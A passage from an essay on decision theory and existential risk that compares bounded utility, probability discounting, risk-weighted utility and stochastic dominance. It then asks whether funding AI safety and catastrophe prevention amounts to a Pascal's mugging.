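| One in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| One in 10 million | 1.45 billion | 0.12 |

If humanity settles space, the break-even rate is the 1.3% per century that Thorstad tests. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate is much lower, about one event every 83 million years. But Tarsney chose pessimistic inputs. If $1 million instead raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future life on Earth were worth 100 times as much per year, the break-even rate could be as high as 0.6% a year.

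Tarsney argues that people should average over their uncertainty about these inputs instead of choosing one value for each. Even a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity settles space and that r is one in 100,000 makes the existential-risk spending more than three times as good as the health spending. He therefore finds the case for focusing on the long run robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world, that case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

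This does not answer the harder version of the objection. Tarsney assumes that people assign precise probabilities and that the main dispute is not about harmful side effects. He notes that an effort could lower humanity's chance of survival, but adds that people would consider it only if they judged that it would raise that chance. If they are wrong about the direction, every figure in the table becomes a loss of the same size.

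## Decision rules that limit the pull of very large payoffs

After every correction to the numbers, some long shots will still have a higher expected value than a safe alternative. People who want to refuse those too need a different rule for choosing, and there are at least four candidates. The following choice shows how they differ. Option A saves 1,000 beings for certain. Option B has a 10^-10 chance, or one in ten billion, of saving 10^16 beings, and otherwise saves nobody. B saves a million beings in expectation, a thousand times as many as A. Both of B's figures are correct by assumption, so distrusting them is not a reason to choose A.

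Anyone who would refuse B no matter how large its payoff must either refuse one of the devil's swaps or have circular preferences. The decision rules differ in their other drawbacks.

### A ceiling on utility

One way to refuse B is to put an upper limit on utility, the number that measures how much an outcome counts in a decision. A simple bounded function of the number of beings saved, n, is

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/10^10)

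Utility rises with every life saved but never goes above 1. Saving ten billion lives has a utility of 0.63, and saving 50 billion has a utility of 0.993. A has a utility of 10^-7. B's payoff of 10^16 lives has a utility of almost exactly 1, but its probability is one in ten billion, so B's expected utility is 10^-10, a thousandth of A's. A larger payoff would not help B, because the utility of its payoff is already almost at the maximum. At B's probability, no payoff is worth more than one life saved for certain.

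The same function makes one play of the St Petersburg game worth about 33 lives instead of infinitely many. There is also a formal argument for a ceiling. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) points out that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory require utility to be bounded. One of them, Continuity, holds that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. Without a ceiling, the St Petersburg game breaks this axiom, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so no gamble between the game and a disaster is worse than a modest certain good.

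No fact about lives determines how high the ceiling should be. The 10^10 in the formula sets the scale, and the preferred option changes from A to B when the scale exceeds about 10^13.

A ceiling also makes people nearly indifferent to further lives once very many are safe. If 100 billion lives are already safe, one more adds only about 1/22,000 as much utility as the first did. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of someone who would be very close to the ceiling after 10^10 years of happy life and who must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first bet gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. This person should choose the first bet, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years.

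If n has to include everyone who exists, the choice can also depend on distant lives. With the function above, distant lives shrink the utility of A and B by the same factor, so A is still better. Most bounded functions don't have this property. For example, with u(n) = n/(n + 10^10), A is a thousand times better than B if nobody else exists, but B is better if there are more than about 10^13 other lives.

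Even the first function can make unlikely stories about the past important. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. Suppose the records describe 100 billion good lives, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that those lives were not good and add nothing to the total. An action that saves 1,000 people only if the records are false would then be better than one that saves 20,000 people only if they are true.

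Defenders can reply that people should count only the lives their own act saves, which makes distant lives and ancient history irrelevant. But the result then depends on what counts as one act. Saving 20 billion people in one act has a utility of 0.86, while saving them in two acts of 10 billion each has a total utility of 1.26. Defenders can also say that the ceiling expresses an attitude to risk, so that every life is equally valuable but people may be cautious about gambling for more of that value. This avoids the claim that later lives matter less, but leads to the same choices.

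Kosonen shows that, if well-being adds up across people, a ceiling can also lead to choosing options that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose ten billion people can either each have one more good year for certain or share a single coin toss that gives everyone 2.1 years or nothing. If each person cares about the expected number of years, everyone prefers the toss. Applying the first function to the total number of years gives the certain year a utility of 0.63 and the toss an expected utility of 0.44, so the certain year ranks higher even though everyone likes it less.

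### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very improbable cases as if they could not happen, an approach called probability discounting. In its simplest version, a person chooses a threshold, ignores every outcome whose probability is lower, and ranks options by the expected value of the remaining outcomes.

Proposed thresholds differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man does not worry about it. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that every decision has some probability below which a rational person may ignore outcomes, but he does not fix a single number. Monton suggests about one in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16. B is worthless under Buffon's threshold, but under Monton's it keeps its full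 expected value of a million lives and beats A. Monton's threshold is still high enough for Pascal to ignore the mugger's promise, since he put the chance that the mugger would keep it at 10^-16.

The simple version depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A could save 1,000 beings in a million equally likely ways, depending on who they are and when the rescue happens. Each of these ways has a probability below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, so A counts as worthless too. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that anyone who ignores improbable states of the world cannot avoid this dependence.

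Treating all outcomes with the same number of survivors as a single outcome helps with A, but not in every case. Suppose that option X saves 1,000 people if a coin lands heads and 1,500 if it lands tails. Option Y saves 1,001 on heads and, on tails, 2,000 plus the number on a ticket drawn from a million numbered tickets. Y saves more people whatever happens. But each of its results on tails has a probability of one in two million, so a person who uses Buffon's threshold ignores them all and chooses X. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would not help, because X and Y do not tie. The essay *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes another version, which ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, but this version can produce circular rankings or other violations of dominance.

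Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the extremes. A payoff is in the upper tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below a threshold ε, and in the lower tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below ε. Tail discounting ranks options by the expected value of the payoffs in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. If ε is one in a million, B's payoff is in the upper tail, so B is worth nothing and A ranks higher. In the coin and ticket example, nearly all of Y's results are outside the tails, so Y ranks above X, as it should.

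The threshold still treats nearly equal probabilities very differently. With ε at one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of saving 10^16 beings is worth about ten billion lives, but lowering the chance to 0.99 in a million makes it worth nothing. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a just-below-threshold chance of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a just-above-threshold chance of creating one. The implications for losses are even more troubling. A person would have to accept a just-below-threshold chance of killing 10^80 people to avoid a just-above-threshold chance of killing one. Defenders can say that the threshold is vague, just as it is vague which long shots are unreasonable. This avoids a sharp line, but the value must still fall from ten billion lives to none within some range of very similar probabilities.

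Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who discount tiny probabilities can lose money for nothing. They violate an axiom called Independence, which holds that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, when both gambles otherwise give the same result.

For example, suppose a person ignores probabilities below one in a million. They hold a ticket with a 0.1% chance of being drawn, and if drawn, it gives a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 10^16 beings. The overall chance is one in 100 million, so they ignore it. They will therefore pay a small fee to swap the ticket for one that is certain to save 1,000 people if the same draw succeeds, since that saves one life in expectation. If the draw succeeds, the original ticket's chance rises to one in 100,000, which is above their threshold, so they pay again to swap back. They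 have then paid two fees and hold the ticket they started with. If the draw fails, they have paid one fee and gained nothing.

A person who looked ahead could refuse the first exchange, or decide at the start to keep the second ticket whatever happened. Kosonen considers several such ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the problem still undermines discounting. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to circular preferences or to judgements much like the fanatic's. Letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid this dilemma.

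Pruss (2022) defends discounting against the common objection that small chances add up, so someone who refuses B every time will eventually miss a great deal. Pruss replies that people can discount when they choose a policy instead of when they make each decision. If someone expects 10,000 independent offers of B, a policy of accepting them all has about a one-in-a-million chance of at least one success. With a threshold of one in a million, B therefore starts to matter at around 10,000 offers, but a single offer with no prospect of others remains negligible.

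Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends discounting on the grounds that people can seldom tell a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-13, and at 10^-13 B would be worth no more than A. This defence does not apply when the probability is known, as it is for a series of coin tosses.

Refusing a gamble because its probability is unknown also has a drawback. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, people who prefer known probabilities to unknown ones will give up for no gain what they could have kept for free. Their argument does not assume, as many earlier ones of this kind did, that rational people expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. It concerns only unknown probabilities, so it does not show that discounting a known small probability is irrational.

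### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

In Buchak's theory, people can weight worse outcomes by more than their probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory's appeal with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable for her to prefer the first.

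Buchak's theory allows this preference by ranking options according to their risk-weighted expected utility:

REU = Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] × u(x)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, x. P≥x is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and P>x is the probability of a better one. The function r rises from 0 to 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. Sheila's even chance of seeing 100 birds then counts as 25.

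With r(p) = p² and equal utility for every life, B is worth 10^-20 × 10^16 = 10^-4 lives. A is certain, so it is still worth 1,000 lives. But a large enough payoff still outweighs a tiny probability, as it did for the last-second effort. B would again be worth more than A if it could save more than 10^23 beings, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure for settling the Solar System is 10^27.

The table shows how many lives saved for certain would be as good as each of three gambles. The first two use the running example's 1% chance.

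| Rule | 1% chance of 8 billion | 1% chance of 10^16 | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 80 million | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Bounded utility, scale 10^10 | 55 million | 100 million | 1 |
| Tail discounting, threshold one in a million | 80 million | 10^14 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 800,000 | 10^12 | 0.0001 |

Only the ceiling greatly limits the effect of N. Under it, averting the catastrophe is less than twice as important when future generations count as when only the living do. Tail discounting leaves a 1% chance unchanged, so it doesn't limit the effect of a very large N when the probability isn't tiny.

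The risk-weighted figures apply when the gamble is the only source of good outcomes. If humanity already has a 90% chance of surviving and the effort raises it to 91%, the weight on survival rises by about 0.018, from 0.81 to 0.828. This makes the effort worth about 145 million of 8 billion lives, more than its expected value of 80 million. If extinction is the worst thing that could happen, a cautious person may therefore have more reason to work to prevent it than someone who maximises expected value.

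### Whether caution could favour extinction

Pettigrew starts from the possibility that extinction is not the worst outcome. He compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities. One lowers the probability of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000. The other works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity, which raises that probability by the same amount. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column shows the weight each future gets when r(p) = p^1.5.

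| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |

He assumes that lowering the probability of extinction raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. The first charity then clearly has the highest expected value, adding about a billion years of happy life. But with r(p) = p^1.5, the miserable future gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. This makes the charity that prevents extinction worse than doing nothing, and the one that hastens it better. With these numbers, the ranking reverses when the exponent reaches about 1.41. An exponent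 of 1.5 is not extreme, since it would lead Sheila to prefer 36 birds for certain to an even chance of 100.

Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines the leader of a roped group of climbers, who cannot consult the others and must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five of the eight would accept the risk, and three would rather go down. He thinks the leader should take the group down, because people who might expose others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious of those others. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who is comfortable with risk may have to choose cautiously for them.

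He does not recommend acting on this conclusion. He says many people will take it as a reason to reject the theory of value behind it, and he leaves open which premise to give up.

The result holds for any initial probability of extinction, and for a wide range of effects that the charities might have on it. It is much more sensitive to the values of the futures and to the probability of the miserable one. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, preventing extinction would again be the better option at an exponent of 1.5. The same would happen if the probability of the miserable future were below about four in 100 million instead of ten in 100 million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three.

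Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the extension to other people's attitudes. They suggest that a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent would explain the intuition about the climber more naturally, though they don't claim that people have such a duty. They also argue that future people's attitudes can't guide a choice that determines which people will exist. In one example, a parent can have a cautious child now, who would face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, who would love risk but be sure of a merely satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours not waiting, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude implies that the parent should have chosen the other.

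Their most practical objection is that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of misery by making a good or mediocre future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. People could instead work against permanent tyranny or factory farming. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war, would also cause suffering and could make a miserable future more likely if humanity survived. This objection does not require rejecting Buchak's theory, but it does not settle what a risk-averse person should do if the only choice were between Pettigrew's two charities.

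Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a strange result of the theory. Suppose life on each of two planets will become either a utopia, with a 70% chance, or a dystopia, and the fates of the two are linked. With r(p) = p², a utopia worth 100 and a dystopia worth −100, this gamble is worth −2 on either planet, slightly worse than extinction at zero. People on the first planet can end their civilisation now, or they can wait for a technology that has an even chance of working and would let them prevent civilisation on the second planet too. Ending it now has a risk-weighted value of −2, while waiting and then ending everything they can has a value of −15.5. Under the theory, they should therefore not wait for a chance to prevent the second gamble, even though that gamble is worse than extinction. Waiting has the lower value because it adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the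 best outcome than from the worst.

### Choosing only what is better at every level

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that one option is rationally better than another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, in the sense used in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt. This rule neither limits utility nor changes the weight of probabilities. Considered alone, neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the better chance of saving at least one being and B has the better chance of saving more than 1,000. A person may therefore choose either.

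As in that argument, uncertainty about value elsewhere can change the comparison. Let X be the unknown amount of value in the rest of the universe, measured in lives. A chance p of gaining V lives is at least as good at every level as a certain gain of v if, for every t, it is at least as likely to make the difference between falling short of t and reaching it:

p × P(t − V ≤ X < t) ≥ P(t − v ≤ X < t)

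Suppose that the probability of X lying further and further from its central value falls exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every s lives of distance. The condition is then

p × (1 − e^(−V/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−v/s)

This means s must be at least about v/p when V is much larger than s and s is much larger than v. A 1% chance of saving a million beings dominates a certain 1,000 if s is about 100,000 lives. B dominates A if s is about 10^13. The condition has the same form as the comparison of A and B under the first bounded function, with s in place of 10^10, so 10^13 appears again. For a 10^-20 chance to dominate A, s would have to be at least 10^23, however large the payoff.

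This is why Tarsney's rule agrees with expected value when probabilities are moderate but lets people refuse extreme long shots. Almost everyone's uncertainty about the rest of the universe is far greater than 100,000 lives. In the running example, suppose the alternative is to build shelters that would save 30 million people for certain. The effort that starts today dominates the shelters if s is about 3.3 billion lives, which is less than the current population of Earth.

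The rule's implications for A and B are much less clear. The Virgo Supercluster has about 10^13 stars. Someone who takes seriously the possibility that one star in a million supports a civilisation of ten billion people is unsure whether 10^17 lives exist there. If that uncertainty has exponential tails, the person has to choose B but may still refuse the 10^-20 chance. Someone confident that there is almost no life elsewhere may choose A.

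Whether B dominates A depends on the shape of the uncertainty as well as its size. If X follows a bell curve, B never dominates A, however wide the curve is. The extreme lower tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that nearly all the probability below a very low level lies just below that level. A's certain 1,000 lives are therefore more likely than B to bring the total up to that level. So people who agree about the expected number of lives in the universe can disagree about whether they must choose B if they disagree about how unlikely the most extreme possibilities are.

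Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects that Tarsney's rule too often fails to rank options. Without uncertainty about the rest of the universe, the rule would not rank a 99.9% chance of saving a billion people above a certain rescue of one. Sempere calls it absurd to say that neither option is better whenever neither dominates. Tarsney can answer that people always have such uncertainty, and that they can ignore a mugger because the rule does not rank the most extreme gambles. But this answer makes an ordinary rescue decision depend on beliefs about distant planets, and Beckstead and Thomas count the same dependence against a ceiling on utility.

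Sempere prefers to keep expected value and use stochastic dominance only when expected values fail. This rule can rank the St Petersburg game below the version that always saves one extra life, because that version dominates it. It gives no reason to choose A over B, because both have finite expected values and B's is a thousand times larger.

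## Whether existential-risk work is a bet on a tiny probability

Many reasons for refusing a long shot apply only when its probability is very small. Work to prevent an existential catastrophe involves at least three probabilities: the chance that the catastrophe happens if nobody does more, the chance that a collective effort averts it, and the chance that one person's work, or one day's work, makes the difference.

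The probability of the catastrophe itself may not be tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a forum post, reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within ten years at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. The post's own guess is about 1%, and it points out that people reason about 1% chances all the time.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, replies that whether an action is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that it changes the outcome, so a high risk is not enough to rule one out. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin to land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a Pascal's mugging because the stranger is almost certainly lying. Thornley thinks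 that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough for AI safety work not to be a Pascal's mugging, because nearly everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company, but he doesn't estimate that chance.

Others have given figures. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate the risk and how much a large government programme could reduce it. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much spending on AI safety would help. Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, guesses what one talented person could do in a career.

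| Event | Probability | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war kills at least 5 billion people within 100 years | at least 17% | Shulman and Thornley |
| The same within ten years | about 1.85% | Shulman and Thornley |
| A $400 billion programme prevents it within those ten years | at least 1 in 1,000 | Shulman and Thornley |
| $1 billion spent on AI safety averts an existential catastrophe | at least 1 in 100,000 | Greaves and MacAskill |
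| One person's career averts a global catastrophe | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | Wiblin |
| A $10,000 gift averts an existential catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | Greaves and MacAskill |

The last figure is just a proportional share of the effect of the $1 billion. In one passage Greaves and MacAskill put the cost at $10 billion, which would make the figure 1 in 100 billion. Estimates of individual contributions are the least certain. A proportional share for $1 million would be 1 in 100 million, about 500,000 times the deliberately pessimistic figure that Tarsney (2023) used for the same sum.

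### Excusing a delay one day at a time

In the running example, a delay of 20 years loses the whole 1% chance, but a delay of one day loses only about 1.4 in a million. Suppose a person ignores any difference in probability smaller than 1 in 100,000. Starting today then seems no better to them than starting tomorrow, and the same is true each day after that. They can see that starting today is much better than never starting, because 1% is far above the threshold, but under this rule they never have a reason to begin. About a week before the deadline, the remaining chance falls below 1 in 100,000, and they can then give up altogether without breaking the rule. If they never start, they will have followed the rule every day and lost 80 million beings in expectation.

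If starting is even slightly inconvenient, the person's preferences are circular. They prefer starting on any later day to starting the day before, and never starting to starting on the last day, but they also prefer starting today to never starting.

The rule's advice also depends on how often the person makes the decision. A seven-day delay loses slightly less than 1 in 100,000, and an eight-day delay loses slightly more. Under the rule, someone who decides each morning can wait forever, while someone who decides once a month should start immediately, although the danger is the same. As *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out, the catastrophe can be divided in this way too, for example into the chance that a pandemic ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. If engineered pandemics carry an existential risk of 3% this century, which is Ord's estimate, the average risk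 for any particular hour is about 1 in 29 million, and ignoring every hour would mean ignoring the entire 3%.

Tail discounting avoids this problem if people apply it to how the world turns out and not to the difference they make. Suppose humanity has a 91% chance of survival if the effort starts today. Neither survival nor extinction is improbable enough to fall in a tail, so the chance of survival lost with each day's delay counts in full. But in Thornley's example, heaven and hell each have a 50% chance, so the stranger's tiny effect on the coin also counts in full. If enough people are waiting for the result, tail discounting implies that people should give him the wallet. It therefore doesn't protect them from a mugger who promises to make a likely good slightly likelier, though it does protect them from one who promises something otherwise very unlikely.

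### Policies, groups and lower thresholds

A person could judge whole policies instead of single days. A policy of starting at once has a 1% chance of success, while a policy of waiting whenever another day's delay seems negligible has none. People seem to think this way about seat belts. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing one on a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for so small a reduction. More likely, people wear seat belts because the habit covers thousands of journeys.

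But someone deciding today can choose to rest today and start tomorrow. If they do start tomorrow, the delay lowers the chance of averting the catastrophe by only 1.4 in a million. The policy matters only if waiting today makes further waiting more likely. It is also unclear which choices belong to the same policy. Under a policy of accepting every long shot, the chance that at least one succeeds could also exceed the threshold, if there are enough independent ones.

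There is a similar case for judging groups instead of individuals. Wiblin objects that, under a threshold, one person could have to reject a project that 100 people should go ahead with, because together they have about 100 times the chance of success. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, imagines an asteroid approaching Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent 1-in-200,000 chance of a hit. If every operator fires, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. If every operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

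Kosonen uses this case to pose a dilemma for people who dismiss existential-risk work because each person's chance of making a difference is negligible. If their rule takes account of what the group can achieve, it no longer excuses individuals from the work. If it doesn't, following it means letting the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject the rule.

A commenter on a summary of this Global Priorities Institute paper objected to counting the group's probability, arguing that someone who cares only about people's welfare should compare the options they have, and that making everyone else fire is not one of them. The commenter considered whether people could avoid this problem by following the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, or by treating their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Both approaches are contested. But the objection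 doesn't justify the threshold, because an operator who maximised expected value would fire without considering the group's probability.

Judging a group's work also requires checking whether its members' small chances add up. A million independent interceptors are much better than one, but giving a million wallets to the same lying stranger achieves no more than giving one. Research on a catastrophe can resemble either case. More researchers help if the main doubt is whether anyone will find a solution in time, but a large group may have hardly any better chance than a small one if the main doubt is whether a solution exists.

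A much lower threshold would avoid the division into days. Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion is so low that, in the linear model, any delay longer than about 32 millionths of a second counts. But it also does not exclude most of the gambles that make people want a threshold, including an effort that starts one second before the deadline. When N is 10^16, it excludes a chance of saving everyone only if that chance is worth fewer than five beings in expectation.

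### How far voting is a good comparison

Wiblin compares existential-risk work with volunteering for a US presidential campaign. He puts a volunteer's chance of swinging the election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and says he has never heard anyone reject campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the chance that a single vote is decisive as k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would therefore never vote to affect the result of an election with more than ten million voters.

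Expected value can still favour voting. Suppose that 100 million people vote in a country of 300 million, that k is 10, and that the better candidate would benefit each resident by $100. One vote for that candidate is then worth

(10/100 million) × 300 million × $100 = $3,000

to the country as a whole. If the country were a tenth of the size, a vote would be ten times as likely to decide the result but would affect a tenth as many people, so it would still be worth $3,000.

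Existential-risk work has no such balance, because N does not depend on how many people do the work. If 100,000 people contribute equally in the running example, each adds a one-in-ten-million chance of success, the same as the voter's chance of being decisive. With N at 8 billion, each person saves 800 beings in expectation, and the comparison with voting is reasonably close. With N at 10^16, each saves a billion, and the extra factor of 1.25 million comes entirely from assumptions about the future. People can check a voter's odds against past elections and see what governments do for their citizens, but they cannot check whether 10^16 beings will live.

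A comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mainly objects that the tiny probability in the argument is the probability of a vast future, which gets smaller as the risk of early extinction gets larger. Suppose survival has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 10^16 lives and otherwise leads to 8 billion. The expected number of lives is then 18 billion, more than half of which comes from the one-in-a-million case. Each of the 100,000 workers has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of making the difference and having this vast future follow.

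Kosonen answers that the argument does not need a vast future. Spending $10,000 on bednets saves about 2.5 lives, and a gift of the same size with a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting extinction matches that if N, the number of lives at stake, is 25 billion. In a similar calculation, she finds that AI safety is the better use of the money if humanity lasts more than another 265 years at a population of 11 billion. The argument then does not have to assume space settlement or digital minds, but the gift is only about as good as bednets, instead of millions of times better. It also still depends on acting on a chance of one in ten billion.

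Voting differs from existential-risk work in other ways. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion of Thornley's post, one reader argued that every voter helps to keep democracy working, even without changing the result. Another said that vote totals influence policy, so a vote can matter without being decisive. If so, people's willingness to vote is weak evidence that they accept tiny chances of huge effects. A third pointed out that people in AI safety often think some respected projects in the field increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that the calculation should include the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one. Voters can also do harm by supporting the worse candidate, but this does not usually put humanity's survival at risk.

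### Greaves and MacAskill on the charge of fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible reasons their argument for prioritising the far future might fail. They respond partly by citing Beckstead and Thomas's argument that refusing long shots has unacceptable consequences. They also argue that the probabilities are not extreme for society as a whole. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet or a seat belt to reduce that risk does not seem fanatical. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a ten-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe.

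That chance, 1 in 100,000, is still below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, though just above the threshold of 1 in 144,768 that the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proposed. But a society willing to spend more can usually expect a larger effect, so the threshold matters less for governments than for individual donors.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the reply is weaker for individuals. A $10,000 gift is about a tenth as likely to make a difference as wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, and they doubt that people base many everyday decisions on odds this small. They are inclined to trust intuitions about society's choice and to distrust intuitions about very small probabilities. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also suggest that the case for giving weight to the far future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

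The individual and social levels are hard to separate, because 100,000 gifts of $10,000 make up the $1 billion. If every donor may ignore a one-in-ten-billion chance, the money is never raised, just as the effort never begins if people dismiss each day's delay as negligible. But a donor whose gift doesn't influence other donors has only that chance. Critics can therefore accept Greaves and MacAskill's figures for society and still say that an individual who gives up a sure good for that chance is taking a Pascalian gamble.

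### The case that counts only people alive today

A government can decide on a whole programme at once, so it faces the larger probability. Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give at least a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion or more people, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

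They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves

330 million × 0.055% = 181,500

US agencies use a "value of a statistical life", based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a lower bound of about $7 million. At the lower bound, the 181,500 American lives saved in expectation are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive.

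Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. Using the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefits of that reduction are more than 20 times the cost.

The objection about tiny probabilities does not apply to this argument because the programme has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, a hundred times the threshold in the example of daily delay. Everyone also benefits through a small reduction in their own risk, which regulators value when they set safety standards for cars. The argument does not depend on an estimate of how many people might live in the distant future.

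The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the benefits no longer cover a $400 billion cost if the reduction is less than about 0.06 points. The result also depends on the value assigned to a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely enough to cover the cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, the benefit is about $206 billion, too little to justify the whole programme, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

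The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Counting future generations would justify far more spending. If 10^16 lives are at stake and each is worth $7 million, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth $7 × 10^19, about 55 million times the undiscounted benefit to Americans. The government could then justify spending $400 billion on the last second of effort before the deadline. By contrast, Shulman and Thornley's method would not justify the United States spending $1 trillion alone on a 0.1-point reduction under their cautious assumptions, though a group of countries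 could share the cost.

They see this limit as an advantage. A government that acted on the larger figure might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They also think the extra spending would reduce existential risk only slightly, because the best measures would already have funding and each new one would have less risk left to remove. In their example, safer research and an early-warning system would each halve a 1% risk. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

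Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, they would provide $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

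If limiting spending to what citizens are willing to pay left existential risk just 0.01 percentage points higher than it could be, the expected loss would be a trillion beings when N is 10^16. Someone who accepts that N therefore still has reason to want more spending. Shulman and Thornley say that such people should try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more rather than press governments to exceed that limit.
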